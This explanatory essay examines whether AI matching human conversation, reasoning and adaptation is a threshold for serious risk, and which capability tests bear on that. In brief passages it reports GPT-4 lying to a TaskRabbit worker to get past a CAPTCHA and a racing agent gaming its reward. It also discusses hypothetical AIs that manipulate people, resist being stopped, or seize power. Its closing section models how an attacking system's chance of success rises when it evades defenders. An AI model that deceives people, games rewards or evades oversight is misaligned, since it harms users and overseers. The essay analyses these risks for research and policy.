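# Human-like conversation and adaptation as a threshold for serious AI risk, and the capability tests that bear on it

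## What does it mean for AI to match human conversation, reasoning and adaptation?

One long-standing view holds that artificial intelligence (AI) becomes a serious risk once it can interact, reason and adapt like a person. A serious risk here means a real chance of mass casualties, major damage to infrastructure or lasting loss of human control over AI. It does not include harm to individuals, though that can also be grave, as when a chatbot helps a fraudster empty a pensioner's account.

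The worry about machines that can think like people is nearly as old as the computer. *Uncontrollable AI as an existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a 1951 BBC script in which the mathematician Alan Turing warned that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do" and wondered where that would leave people. In popular writing, the worry is now about artificial general intelligence (AGI). TechTarget's *AI existential risk*, an article for business readers, describes AGI as machines "able to think and experience the world like a human" and reports the fear that they could outwit people. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, posed no significant threat to humanity's survival because its understanding of the world and its generality were too limited. It says a major threat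 "might need" the deep understanding across many fields that lets humans carry out long, complicated plans or invent powerful technologies.

Thinking, experiencing and understanding are different things. The question here is what a machine can do, so experience can be set aside: whether a machine feels anything makes no difference to whether it can shut down a power station. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) likewise describe the capabilities that could lead to loss of control purely by a system's outputs and their effects, and assume nothing about consciousness.

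### Three abilities, and two ways of matching them

In conversation, a bank clerk can listen to a customer ask about a missing payment, talk about a holiday, make a joke and then say "so can you fix it?", and still know that "it" means the payment. Someone is reasoning when they find the kitchen dark but the hall light on, and conclude that a fuse has blown and the street still has power. Adaptation means working out from experience how to act in an unfamiliar situation, without being told the rules. For example, a guest who can't read the instructions to a foreign board game may learn which moves are legal by trying some.

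Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge or skill during use and keeping it across later sessions, as when the guest still knows the game a month later. A system could adapt well within one session and start from nothing in the next.

A machine can have one of these abilities without having them all. A satellite navigation device, for example, can work out the quickest route across a city but cannot hold a conversation. Conversation, reasoning and adaptation are easy to treat as one ability because people tend to have them together.

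The word "match" is also ambiguous. A machine can match a person by behaving so that observers take it for human, or by getting results as good as a person's. A chess program beats the people it plays by searching through enormous numbers of positions, but nobody mistakes it for a human. An actor can do the reverse, playing a surgeon convincingly without being able to operate.

The Turing test measures how well a machine can imitate a person in a text conversation with a judge, who tries to tell the two apart. "Human-level AI" is instead a standard of performance, meaning AI that performs about as well as a person across most cognitive tasks. Bengio and colleagues define AGI more strictly, as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Both definitions leave open which people the AI is compared with, and that choice can change the result. A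 program that plays chess, writes code or answers questions about viruses can outperform a typical adult but still do worse than an expert.

For most routes to serious harm, an AI's performance seems to matter more than its resemblance to a person. A flaw in a water company's software is open to any attacker who can find it, human-like or not. But some harm depends on influencing people, and there performance and human-likeness are harder to separate. The capabilities that Bengio and colleagues list as relevant to loss of control include persuasion, deception and theory of mind, which is the ability to infer what others believe and want. A good conversationalist has a fair amount of all three, so human-like conversation is itself relevant to serious risk.

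### What kind of threshold?

Taken literally, the claim that AI "becomes a serious risk once" it is human-like means that there is no serious risk before that point and that there is serious risk afterwards. People who repeat the claim often mean only one of these, or something weaker than either.

On the necessary reading, AI cannot be a serious risk without human-like ability, which implies that a system with obvious gaps in its reasoning or adaptation is safe for now. On the sufficient reading, human-like ability is enough on its own to make AI a serious risk. On the warning-sign reading, human-likeness and danger only tend to occur together, so seeing one is a reason to look for the other.

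Two yes-or-no questions about a system, whether it is human-like and whether it is dangerous, give four cases.

| | Not dangerous | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-like** | Refutes the sufficient reading | Fits all three readings |
| **Not human-like** | Fits all three readings | Refutes the necessary reading |

On the warning-sign reading, an AI system is more likely to be dangerous if it is human-like than if it isn't, so a single exception doesn't refute the reading. A falling barometer doesn't cause storms, and some storms arrive without one, but sailors still benefit from watching it. The reading would fail if there were many exceptions or if the sign came too late. If AI systems always became dangerous a year before they became human-like, a final count would show a perfect match between the two, but the sign would have warned no one in time.

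There is decent reason to expect some association between an AI's skill at conversation and its skill at programming and planning. Developers train one large model on a wide range of material, and the training that improves its conversation may also improve the other two. How strongly these skills are correlated is an empirical question.

*Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubts that people would see AI cross the important line. It points out that a chimpanzee's brain is much like a human brain at about a quarter of the size, and that an observer comparing the two could not have told which species would walk on the moon. AI might likewise cross a critical point, such as the ability to automate all AI research, unnoticed inside a laboratory. The analogy seems limited, because it is about inspecting brains, while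 tests of conversation or adaptation examine what systems do. An observer would have learned much more by watching how chimpanzees and humans behave. But outsiders could still miss a warning sign inside a laboratory, because a company may use a system internally for some time before they have access to it.

According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives the system the opportunity. A system with every human ability would lack that opportunity if it ran on a computer with no outside connections. The sufficient reading therefore cannot be right as a claim about ability alone. It is more plausible that human-like ability is enough given the way companies can be expected to deploy it, with internet access and permission to act, but this is a claim about people and institutions as much as about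 machines.

### The rival view

The main alternative is to track specific capabilities instead of comparing AI with people in general. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, proposes that policy should depend on progress in three areas: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research and development. Its authors see little use in asking whether a system has reached AGI, because AI abilities are what they and others call jagged, far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. An AI system might automate much of the economy before it can fold clothes, so no single point marks the arrival of AGI. They still use the word "superintelligence" for systems vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks, so their objection is to vague thresholds below that level.

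*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) says that AIs "only need a few specific capabilities to cause catastrophe", which counts against reading the threshold as necessary for serious risk.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He counts a system as having advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, and he thinks this need not amount to human-level AI or AGI. But the systems that concern him must also plan as agents and have strategic awareness, which sound much like what people mean by a machine that thinks. He admits that his definition may include systems too weak to be dangerous.

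In practice, the rival view takes the form of capability thresholds, which are preset levels of a dangerous capability at which a developer must add stronger safeguards. These thresholds are the most common approach in AI companies' safety frameworks, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

### The vocabulary of testing

A capability is something a system can do, together with how well it can do it under given conditions. A dangerous capability is one that could contribute directly to serious harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls capability an "imperfect proxy for risk", because risk also depends on how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared.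 The case for using this proxy anyway is that evaluators can measure what a model does far more easily than they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

Propensity is what a system tends to do, rather than what it can do, and testing it takes a different kind of experiment from testing capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives a model a role in a simulated workplace and supplies a dangerous capability ready-made, usually as a software tool. The model doesn't need the skill to build the capability itself, so the test records whether the model uses it.

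Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other resources they have. An uplift study measures this by comparing the results of a group that uses the AI with those of a group that has, say, only an internet connection. An AI system that recites instructions people could find in a minute with any search engine may provide no uplift, even if its answers sound alarming.

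Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. If elicitation is poor, a low score mostly reflects the testers' methods, not the model's ability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes tests of dangerous capabilities that can show when a model reaches a threshold, provided that elicitation was sufficient.

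The harness is the software around a model in a test, which supplies its tools, memory and instructions. (Some writers reserve the word "scaffold" for the part that connects the model to particular tools.) The harness also turns a language model into an agent. On its own, a language model only takes in and produces text, so it can describe how to book a train ticket but can't book one. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a program for editing files, and the model can request a tool in its output. Ordinary software detects the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model receives next, which the model uses to produce its next step. This cycle repeats until the job is done or something stops it. Because a model can take in only so much text at a time, the harness may also save notes to a file and load them later, which serves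 as a memory. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a single prompt by this loop, which allows a system to try one strategy, detect that it failed and switch to another. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent works with little to no human oversight. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that the autonomy that makes agents useful also makes them harder to evaluate.

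This makes it harder to say what "an AI" can do. Some of what looks like adaptation comes from the loop and the saved notes, while the model itself has not changed since training. The same model may fail a test of adaptation in one harness and pass it in another. Danger also varies with the setup, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that practical consequences depend on the surrounding software, permissions, resources and users.

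### Which readings can evidence test?

The necessary reading is the easiest to refute, because one clear case in the bottom right of the table would be enough. That case would be a system that falls short of people in conversation, reasoning or adaptation but still has a capability that creates a serious risk. Researchers need to decide beforehand what counts as falling short and what counts as a serious risk. Otherwise a defender of the reading can relabel any dangerous system as human-like, and a critic can always find some small thing it does badly. Researchers also can't wait for a catastrophe to test the reading. They can study earlier steps, such as whether a model gives novices real uplift with a weapon, but they still have to infer the step from there to mass casualties.

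Evidence bears less directly on the sufficient reading. Refuting it would take a system that matches people in all three abilities and some way of showing that the system was not dangerous. The absence of disaster would show little, because even if the chance of catastrophe were one in ten each year, five years would pass without one about 59% of the time. Stronger evidence would be a human-like system that showed no dangerous capability on any test, even under thorough elicitation.

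If human-likeness is treated as a warning sign of serious risk, the relevant evidence is when AI systems first met some standard of human-likeness and when they first showed a given dangerous capability. These dates are easy to compare, but the sample is small because a handful of companies build the leading models by similar methods. The dates are also imprecise. A model may have an ability for months before anyone tests for it, so the first positive result gives only the latest possible date for when the ability appeared.

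## Why would AI that matches humans be dangerous?

Billions of people can converse, reason and adapt, but hardly any could cause a catastrophe. Anyone who thinks AI would become a serious risk just by matching people has to explain how a machine with human abilities would differ from one more person. The case for this view consists mostly of arguments, the oldest from the 1950s.

### From matching people to surpassing them

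One answer is that the machine wouldn't stay at human level for long. In his BBC radio talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) said that machine thinking, once started, would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

The statistician I. J. Good (1959) argued in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* that a machine good enough at designing machines can design a better one, which can design a better one still. He expected this "explosion" to end in utopia or in human extermination, depending on how the machines handled it. In the best-known version of the argument, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good concluded that an ultraintelligent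 machine could design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

The 1965 version doesn't support the sufficient reading because it starts with a machine that far surpasses every genius. A machine that merely matched human engineers would design machines about as well as they do, and they have been designing machines for decades without causing an intelligence explosion. The 1959 version starts lower, with a machine that only has to be good enough to design a better one. But that standard covers only engineering, and a machine might meet it while being very bad at casual conversation.

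"Unquestionably" is also too strong, because improvements may get harder to find. If each generation improved half as much as the one before, the total improvement (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on) would never exceed twice the first step. If each improvement were at least as large as the one before, the total would grow without limit. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't settle which would happen. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. *Mocking AI Panic*, an article that quotes Turing's remark, says that this century's pundits have usually overstated AI's progress too.

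### Copies times speed

AI that matches humans would be dangerous, according to the usual argument, because developers could copy it. Suppose a machine does AI research exactly as well as a good human researcher. One such machine would add little to a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, but the laboratory could run many. Raising and educating a scientist takes more than twenty years, while a developer can copy a finished model like any other computer file and may be able to run each copy faster than a person thinks.

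As an illustration, 1,000 copies, each working ten times as fast as a person, would give the laboratory the labour of 10,000 researchers, ten times its human staff. I. J. Good thought that a computer's pulse rate might be a million times the brain's. But a faster pulse rate doesn't make thought faster by the same factor, and he still expected an ultraintelligent machine to need a vast number of operations running in parallel.

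Running more copies of an AI and running them faster both take computing power. If one copy needs one chip to run at human speed and ten chips to run ten times as fast, 1,000 fast copies need 10,000 chips. A developer with 2,000 chips gets the labour of 2,000 researchers at most, whether it runs 2,000 copies at human speed or 200 at ten times that speed. And while a chip is running a copy, it can't run the experiments needed for that copy's research.

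Those experiments also take time. If waiting for experiments takes up a fraction *w* of a research project's time, and extra labour makes the rest of the work *k* times faster, the whole project runs 1/(*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*) times as fast as before. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the project spent waiting for experiments | Speed-up if the other work goes 10 times faster | Speed-up if the other work goes 10,000 times faster |
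|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.25 |

When experiments take up 40% of the project, making the other work 10,000 times faster instead of 10 times faster barely helps. The table's assumption that extra labour speeds up all the other work is optimistic, since 10,000 researchers can't divide every train of thought between them. But the table may also understate the speed-up, because better researchers might need fewer or smaller experiments. Even a speed-up of 2.5 would matter, since five years of progress would take two years.

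According to Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that better AI will often require data from slow and costly interactions with the real world, which makes a sudden takeoff very unlikely. That seems more convincing for a robot learning to nurse patients than for an AI learning to write programs, because a computer can check a program in seconds. Developers have begun to measure how much of their own research AI does, but AI can do a large share of the work and still speed up the research only modestly, for the reason in the table.

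Because it can be copied, a human-level AI researcher differs from one more human researcher, though nobody can yet say with confidence by how much. Even a large speed-up would only bring more capable machines sooner, and showing that they would do harm takes a further argument. Good believed that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The danger is that the machine might not be that docile, but his argument for the explosion gives no reason to expect this.

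### Taking over human roles

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) states that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society and humanity, and its argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. It called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter has 31,810 signatures, according to its web page. The signatories thought that AI was already becoming human-competitive at general tasks, and they cited two papers about GPT-4 as support, including OpenAI's own technical report.

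The letter's central passage questions whether to let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, to automate away all the jobs, to develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, or to risk losing control of civilisation. Only the last two clearly concern serious risk, and the letter doesn't explain how being competitive with humans leads to either.

One possible argument is that a general system that can do any desk job can also do harmful work, such as fraud, hacking and censorship. People who want to do large-scale harm have usually needed helpers, who can refuse, leak the plan or ask for more money. A dictator, for example, needs police officers who will follow orders. If machines could fill these roles, one person with bad intentions could do what used to take an organisation. Unlike one more human, the machines would come in large numbers and might never refuse.

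The argument that AI matching humans would be dangerous depends on which humans it matches. A system that matched a typical adult could do many jobs, but it couldn't design a virus or break into a power company's network. For that it would have to match a small number of experts, who also need laboratories, materials and time. AI that matches humans could also do protective work, such as security engineering. The argument is strongest for harms that depend mainly on having many obedient workers, such as surveillance and repression. For weapons, skill in the relevant field matters much more than how general the system is.

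### Adaptation and precautions

Most precautions depend on a guess about how the thing they contain will behave. A simple latch keeps sheep in a field because sheep don't experiment with latches, but it wouldn't hold an animal that tried things, noticed what moved the latch and remembered it. Likewise, a precaution that blocks the ways software has misbehaved before may not stop a system that can look for new ones.

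*Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a July commentary from the think tank Brookings, describes a mild example. Websites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles that are easy for people and hard for software, to keep automated programs out. Researchers told GPT-4 to get past one by hiring a human, without telling it how. It pretended to be a person with impaired vision to persuade a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to help. The researchers hadn't wanted it to lie, but they had told it to get past the puzzle, so the episode shows what the model could do for someone else's purpose and gives little evidence about whether it has purposes of its own.

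In 1951, computing pioneers were already arguing about whether a machine could surprise its makers. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) recounts that the physicist Douglas Hartree told listeners that a machine carries out its programmer's instructions "literally and blindly". He was following the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, who held that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to perform. The mathematician Max Newman had reservations, because programmers could write routines whose course they couldn't predict. Turing agreed that a machine does only what we order it to do, but he rejected the usual conclusion that it could never surprise us, because we may not know what the consequences of our orders will be.

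Some precautions, however, don't depend on predicting behaviour. Disconnecting a power station's controls from the internet, for example, prevents even an inventive intruder from reaching them that way. Understanding AI lists this among the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor's camp prefers over limits on the models. People can adapt too, by revising their precautions. Adaptation is most worrying where a system can try many things faster than its overseers notice, and where somebody has already given it the access it needs.

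### Abilities that improve together

People who worry about losing control of AI often argue that planning, persuasion and deception are likely to improve together. To help people well, an assistant has to predict what they believe and how they will react, and the same skill would help it mislead them. A system that can carry out a long plan for a user could also use that ability against them. Developers might therefore build a skilled deceiver without intending to.

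If this is right, a machine that matched people in conversation, reasoning and adaptation would probably also have most of the abilities needed to manipulate them. This gives the sufficient reading some support, but only a limited amount. Abilities that improved together in one generation of models might not do so in the next, if developers trained it differently. Experimenters can also measure persuasion directly instead of inferring it from general ability. And a model that is skilled at deception may still have little tendency to deceive. On this argument, danger would probably rise gradually as these abilities improve, without a jump at the point where AI matches people.

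### Would the machine have harmful aims?

If a developer trained a system only to predict what a skilled person would do next, and the system then acted on those predictions, it could solve problems at a human level in most fields without having aims of its own. It might do nothing worse than the people it imitated, in which case matching humans would not be enough to make an AI seriously dangerous.

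An AI that only imitates people might still be dangerous. Some people do terrible things, and a user could ask the system to imitate one of them. There is also no good evidence on whether a very capable imitator would keep behaving like a person in situations no person has faced. Current systems aren't pure imitators. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results, and Brookings notes that this has improved performance in mathematics and coding, where the answers are clear. A system that learns from results may find methods that no human would use. In an example from Brookings, an agent rewarded for points in a computer racing game learned to collect them by going round in circles instead of finishing the race.

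The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this kind of failure to its extreme in a thought experiment that Brookings retells. People tell a superintelligent machine to make paper clips. It takes resources from everything else to make more of them, and then fights anyone who tries to stop it.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, thinks that fears like this rest on flawed intuitions about intelligence. She was responding to *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In a later podcast debate with Russell, described in *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean even when our instructions are incomplete. A machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to do a simple task would lack ordinary common sense, she argued, so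 it would be a mistake to call it superhuman. According to Towards Data Science's *Existential risk from AI*, a summary of an interview with her, she also thinks that intelligence can't be separated from social life, so a truly intelligent AI built to be of value to people would probably pick up common sense and ethics.

Russell replied that a powerful system could pursue beneficial or harmful goals, and that it is very hard to write down everything we mean by "good" as a single objective. The account of the debate suggests that he and Mitchell were using "intelligent" in different senses. Russell meant the ability to influence the future flexibly in pursuit of many different goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being helpful or benevolent.

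Defining intelligence to include good will doesn't remove the danger, because a machine without good will could be just as powerful, whatever we call it. Mitchell makes the stronger argument that a system able to hold a human-like conversation ought to know that someone who asks for paper clips doesn't want the world buried in them. But a machine can know what people want without acting on it. A commenter on the account compares this to grown children, who may understand what their parents hoped they would want and still want something else. A confidence trickster also understands the victim's wishes very well. Mitchell's argument gives reason to think disaster through misunderstanding is less likely, but it gives little reassurance about a machine that understands people and has other aims, or one that faithfully serves a malicious user.

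### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that capability alone does not give AI power. Their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, rejects the picture of AI as something like a separate species and compares it with electricity and the internet, which also transformed society. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger, quotes their proposal to split the "slippery" idea of intelligence into capability and power. A brilliant adviser with no budget, staff or authority, for example, has little power. According to a summary of the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, they think humans owe their power to tools and not to raw intelligence. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor said that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they can wield power.

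This counts against the reading that matching humans is sufficient for serious risk, as does the point that a system needs an opportunity to do harm. It also means that people can do a lot to reduce the risk. The summary lists ways of keeping control that don't require the machine to have good aims, including audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when something goes wrong, and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires.

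Capability is different from power, but companies and governments may choose to hand power to AI systems. A firm that lets AI agents approve payments can undercut a rival that pays people to check each one. An AI system that is good at persuasion could also influence the people who decide how much access it gets. The prediction that institutions will be cautious is therefore a separate claim, and it deserves less confidence than the distinction between capability and power.

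Other critics say that the word "normal" hides how much change the pair expect. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting gradual progress over the next few decades towards something very much like AGI, able to substitute for humans in much of what they do. *AI is not normal technology* accepts many of the pair's points about slow adoption but argues that they understate AI's impact. Neither criticism challenges the distinction itself, but the first makes it less reassuring, because if such systems are coming, even slowly, people will repeatedly have to decide how much power to give them.

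### The threshold as reassurance

Some writers use the human-level threshold to reassure people. If AI becomes dangerous only when it matches humans, and that is a long way off, then so is the danger. Brookings argues roughly this. It accepts that building generally intelligent systems would be "extremely risky" until researchers make progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what its developers intend. But it considers such systems remote, and wants policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) is harsher, and claims that talk of existential risk diverts attention from the concentration of economic and computing power already under way.

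Brookings bases its claim about how far off general intelligence is partly on a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of 475 AI researchers, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. They may still have expected it to arrive soon through another method, and the question wasn't about which systems would be dangerous.

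The commentary's July 2025 claim that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a normal human technician now looks outdated. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, according to ratings by its own models. This figure deserves some suspicion because it is a company's claim about its own product, but it is still evidence.

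Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, offered a similar reassurance in a 2024 post on X. He wrote that researchers needed at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before urgently working out how to control systems much smarter than people. Brookings quotes him saying in the same year that general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades" and would not arrive as a single event. In 2023, he and the computer scientist Jacob Browning had argued that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence. The magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still considers large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

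LeCun's comparison of AI with cats is good evidence that AI lacks something animals have. A cat can judge a jump onto a wardrobe it has never seen before, and it learned to do so without reading anything. But AI can do things no cat can, such as write a computer program or explain a paper on virology, and abilities like those matter more for most routes to serious harm. The comparison is therefore poor evidence about whether AI is safe.

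In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says the world is "considerably closer to real danger" than it was in 2023. He and LeCun could both be right if the danger doesn't require human-level AI. Brookings assumes that it does require it, and says that failures of today's narrower systems may be dire but stay within particular domains. That limit is more reassuring in some domains than in others, since a failure confined to virology could still kill a great many people.

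## Could AI be dangerous before it matches humans?

If the threshold is a necessary condition, AI can't be a serious risk until it has human-like abilities. Brookings expects that measures to protect human safety will become necessary "as we move toward generally intelligent AI systems". If AI can be dangerous well before it matches humans, waiting for human-level AI before taking precautions will be too late.

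An AI that lacks a human ability could still be dangerous if it can do harm without that ability. Programs have won at the war strategy game StarCraft without emotions or any deep grasp of human experience, so AI might not need these to win a more serious contest either. People are also specialised in ways that have little to do with power. We recognise human faces far better than other objects, for instance, and our languages have probably developed to suit our brains. A machine could do badly at tasks like these and still be very good at finding flaws in software.

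People use "human-level AI" to refer to different developments that may happen years apart. Some mean AI that can speed up AI research, and others mean AI that could seize control or do most jobs. Each requires a different set of abilities, and none obviously requires all the abilities people have.

### Uneven progress

Suppose a harmful task takes three skills, and AI reaches human level at the first in 2022, the second in 2025 and the third in 2028. In 2028, AI can do the task the way a person would, and it has had six years to go beyond people at the first skill. AI can't reach human level at every skill, including those the task doesn't use, before 2028, and it will probably take longer. In general, AI becomes able to do a harmful task by the time it reaches human level at every skill, and earlier unless the task needs the last skill to reach that level.

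AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies the future of AI, similarly concluded that the first machine at least as good as a person at every skill would be much better at many of them, and might look "very super-human". It also warned that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine technically qualifies. The argument that copying makes AI dangerous relies on the same unevenness, since the copies would have ordinary skill but together produce far more than any person.

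Karl von Wendt, a German science-fiction novelist who also writes about AI risk, called it a common mistake to judge the danger of AI by an "anthropomorphic benchmark". In *Where are the red lines for AI?* (2022), he imagined a system that is superhuman at strategy and persuasion and manipulates people into a nuclear war, although it can't recognise images or control a robot. He concluded that the line between harmless and dangerous AI must lie somewhere below human-level ability in most domains. This conclusion goes further than his example supports, because the example shows that a system with large gaps in its abilities could be dangerous, but not that developers will build one before a more rounded system.

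A defender of the necessary reading can also make a narrower claim, that AI may not need every human skill to be dangerous but always needs human-level conversation, reasoning and adaptation. This is harder to dismiss, since it's difficult to think of a catastrophe that takes no reasoning. However, a task may need less reasoning than a person is capable of, and a system may make up for poor reasoning with something else.

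### Other ways to the same result

When a chess program first beat the world's best player, grandmasters probably still had better intuition about which positions were promising. The program won because it could search many more moves. Even after Go programs could beat the best humans, intermediate players found that they could win by exploiting a weakness in how the programs dealt with loops of stones. Before that, most people would have assumed that any player able to beat a champion would see such an attack coming.

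Both cases suggest that a machine may be able to do a task without a skill that people need for it. They also suggest that a machine that gets its results in an unusual way may have unusual weaknesses, which its opponents can exploit once they find them. That is somewhat reassuring for defenders, but Go players could lose many games while they looked for the weakness, and the defenders of a power grid might not get a second chance.

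AI research may offer similar opportunities. A system without a good researcher's sense of which ideas are worth pursuing could still try every plausible idea and keep what worked, if the experiments were cheap enough. Such a system might also speed up human researchers enough for them to soon automate the rest of the work. In that case, the point to watch for would be when AI brought full automation within reach, before it could do research alone.

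Some substitutes come from outside the model. Saved notes can stand in for a lasting memory and may be enough for a plan that takes weeks. A person can also supply what the system lacks. A malicious user could plan a campaign, choose the moment and avoid attention, while leaving the technical work to a system that is brilliant at that one job but can't do the rest. This seems to me the strongest case against the necessary reading, because the person and machine together have every human ability even when the machine has very few.

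### Crucial capabilities

In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), the AI researcher Kaj Sotala wrote that an AI with the abilities needed to take over the world "and only those" would be just as much of a threat as a superintelligence, though it would be too unimpressive in many fields to count as one. He called such abilities crucial capabilities and concentrated on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. In the book chapter he was summarising, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, he writes that they could arrive at any point between "narrow AI", which does one kind of task, and full superintelligence.

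Sotala argues that a machine needs to surpass people only in the dimensions of intelligence that matter for the harm. A mind quite unlike a human one could do that while being hopeless in every other dimension. This answers a common argument against worrying about AI, that intelligence has many dimensions and so no machine could simply have more of it than people do.

The level at which a crucial capability becomes dangerous depends on the world as well as on the AI. An AI skilled enough at biological attack to cause a catastrophe in a poorly prepared country might do little harm to one with good vaccines and disease surveillance. The danger also depends on what the AI controls. Sotala observes that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they controlled a nuclear power's arsenal. By the same reasoning, an AI well below human level could do enormous damage if a government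 put it in charge of something dangerous enough.

Sotala also doubts that a hostile AI would wait until it was sure of winning. If several AI systems were preparing to seize power, each might act early, despite a low chance of success, because it feared another would act first. A failed attempt could still kill many people. He therefore defines a "major strategic advantage" as enough power to threaten a catastrophe, which he sets at ten million or more deaths, but not enough to rule the world.

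*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) also casts doubt on a single human-level threshold. It questions whether humans are truly general and calls AGI a flawed concept for describing the future of AI. Yann LeCun, one of its authors, has often reassured people that human-level AI is far off. If the paper is right, the distance to AGI is a poor measure of how safe we are.

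### When trying again replaces skill

A machine can also make up for a lack of skill by trying many times, so judging it on one attempt can understate the danger. For example, a system that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts at a harmful task has a probability of 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%, of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts.

Suppose that each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a 20% chance that defenders catch and stop the system, and a 70% chance that nothing happens and it can try again. Attempts where nothing happens only delay the outcome, so the chance that the system succeeds before it is caught is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or about 33%, even if it can keep trying indefinitely.

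| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts needed for a 95% chance, if nobody intervenes | Chance of ever succeeding, if each attempt has a 20% chance of ending in capture |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 5% |
| 10% | 29 | 33% |
| 50% | 5 | 71% |

A weak system can eventually succeed by trying repeatedly if there are no defenders, but skill matters a great deal when defenders can catch it. For a system that succeeds on 10% of attempts and is caught on 20%, halving the chance of capture would help exactly as much as doubling its skill, since either change raises its chance of succeeding before it is caught to 50%. A system that is bad at an attack but good at going unnoticed may therefore be more dangerous than its success rate suggests.

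Real attempts are rarely independent, because whatever made one attempt fail often makes the next one fail too. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at problems in mathematics and programming. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs to fix, one model solved 15.9% of the problems with a single attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts, which beat the best single-attempt result by any system at the time, 43%. But if the model had had a 15.9% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. It must have had little or no chance on many of the problems.

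*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the pattern with results on 128 mathematics problems. On any one problem, the chance of failing every time shrinks quickly, as in the illustration. Across the whole set, progress slows because the model soon solves the easy problems and hardly ever succeeds on the rest. Repetition doesn't help where a skill is missing. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, the small Pythia models solved no problems in a programming contest set, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Newer models have the same limitation. When Qwen3.8-Max made three attempts at each of a large set of scientific computing tasks, it solved none in 20 of the 46 task families, according to *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026).

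Repetition is also useless to someone who can't tell which attempt worked. Brown and colleagues found that between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of mathematics problems that a model had answered correctly at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When they used standard methods to choose one answer, the largest improvement in accuracy was from 40.50% to 41.41%. An intruder usually knows at once whether a password has worked, but someone trying to make a dangerous virus may need a laboratory and weeks of work to find out, and each failure uses up materials and may attract attention. Repetition therefore seems a much better substitute for skill in cyberattacks than in biology.

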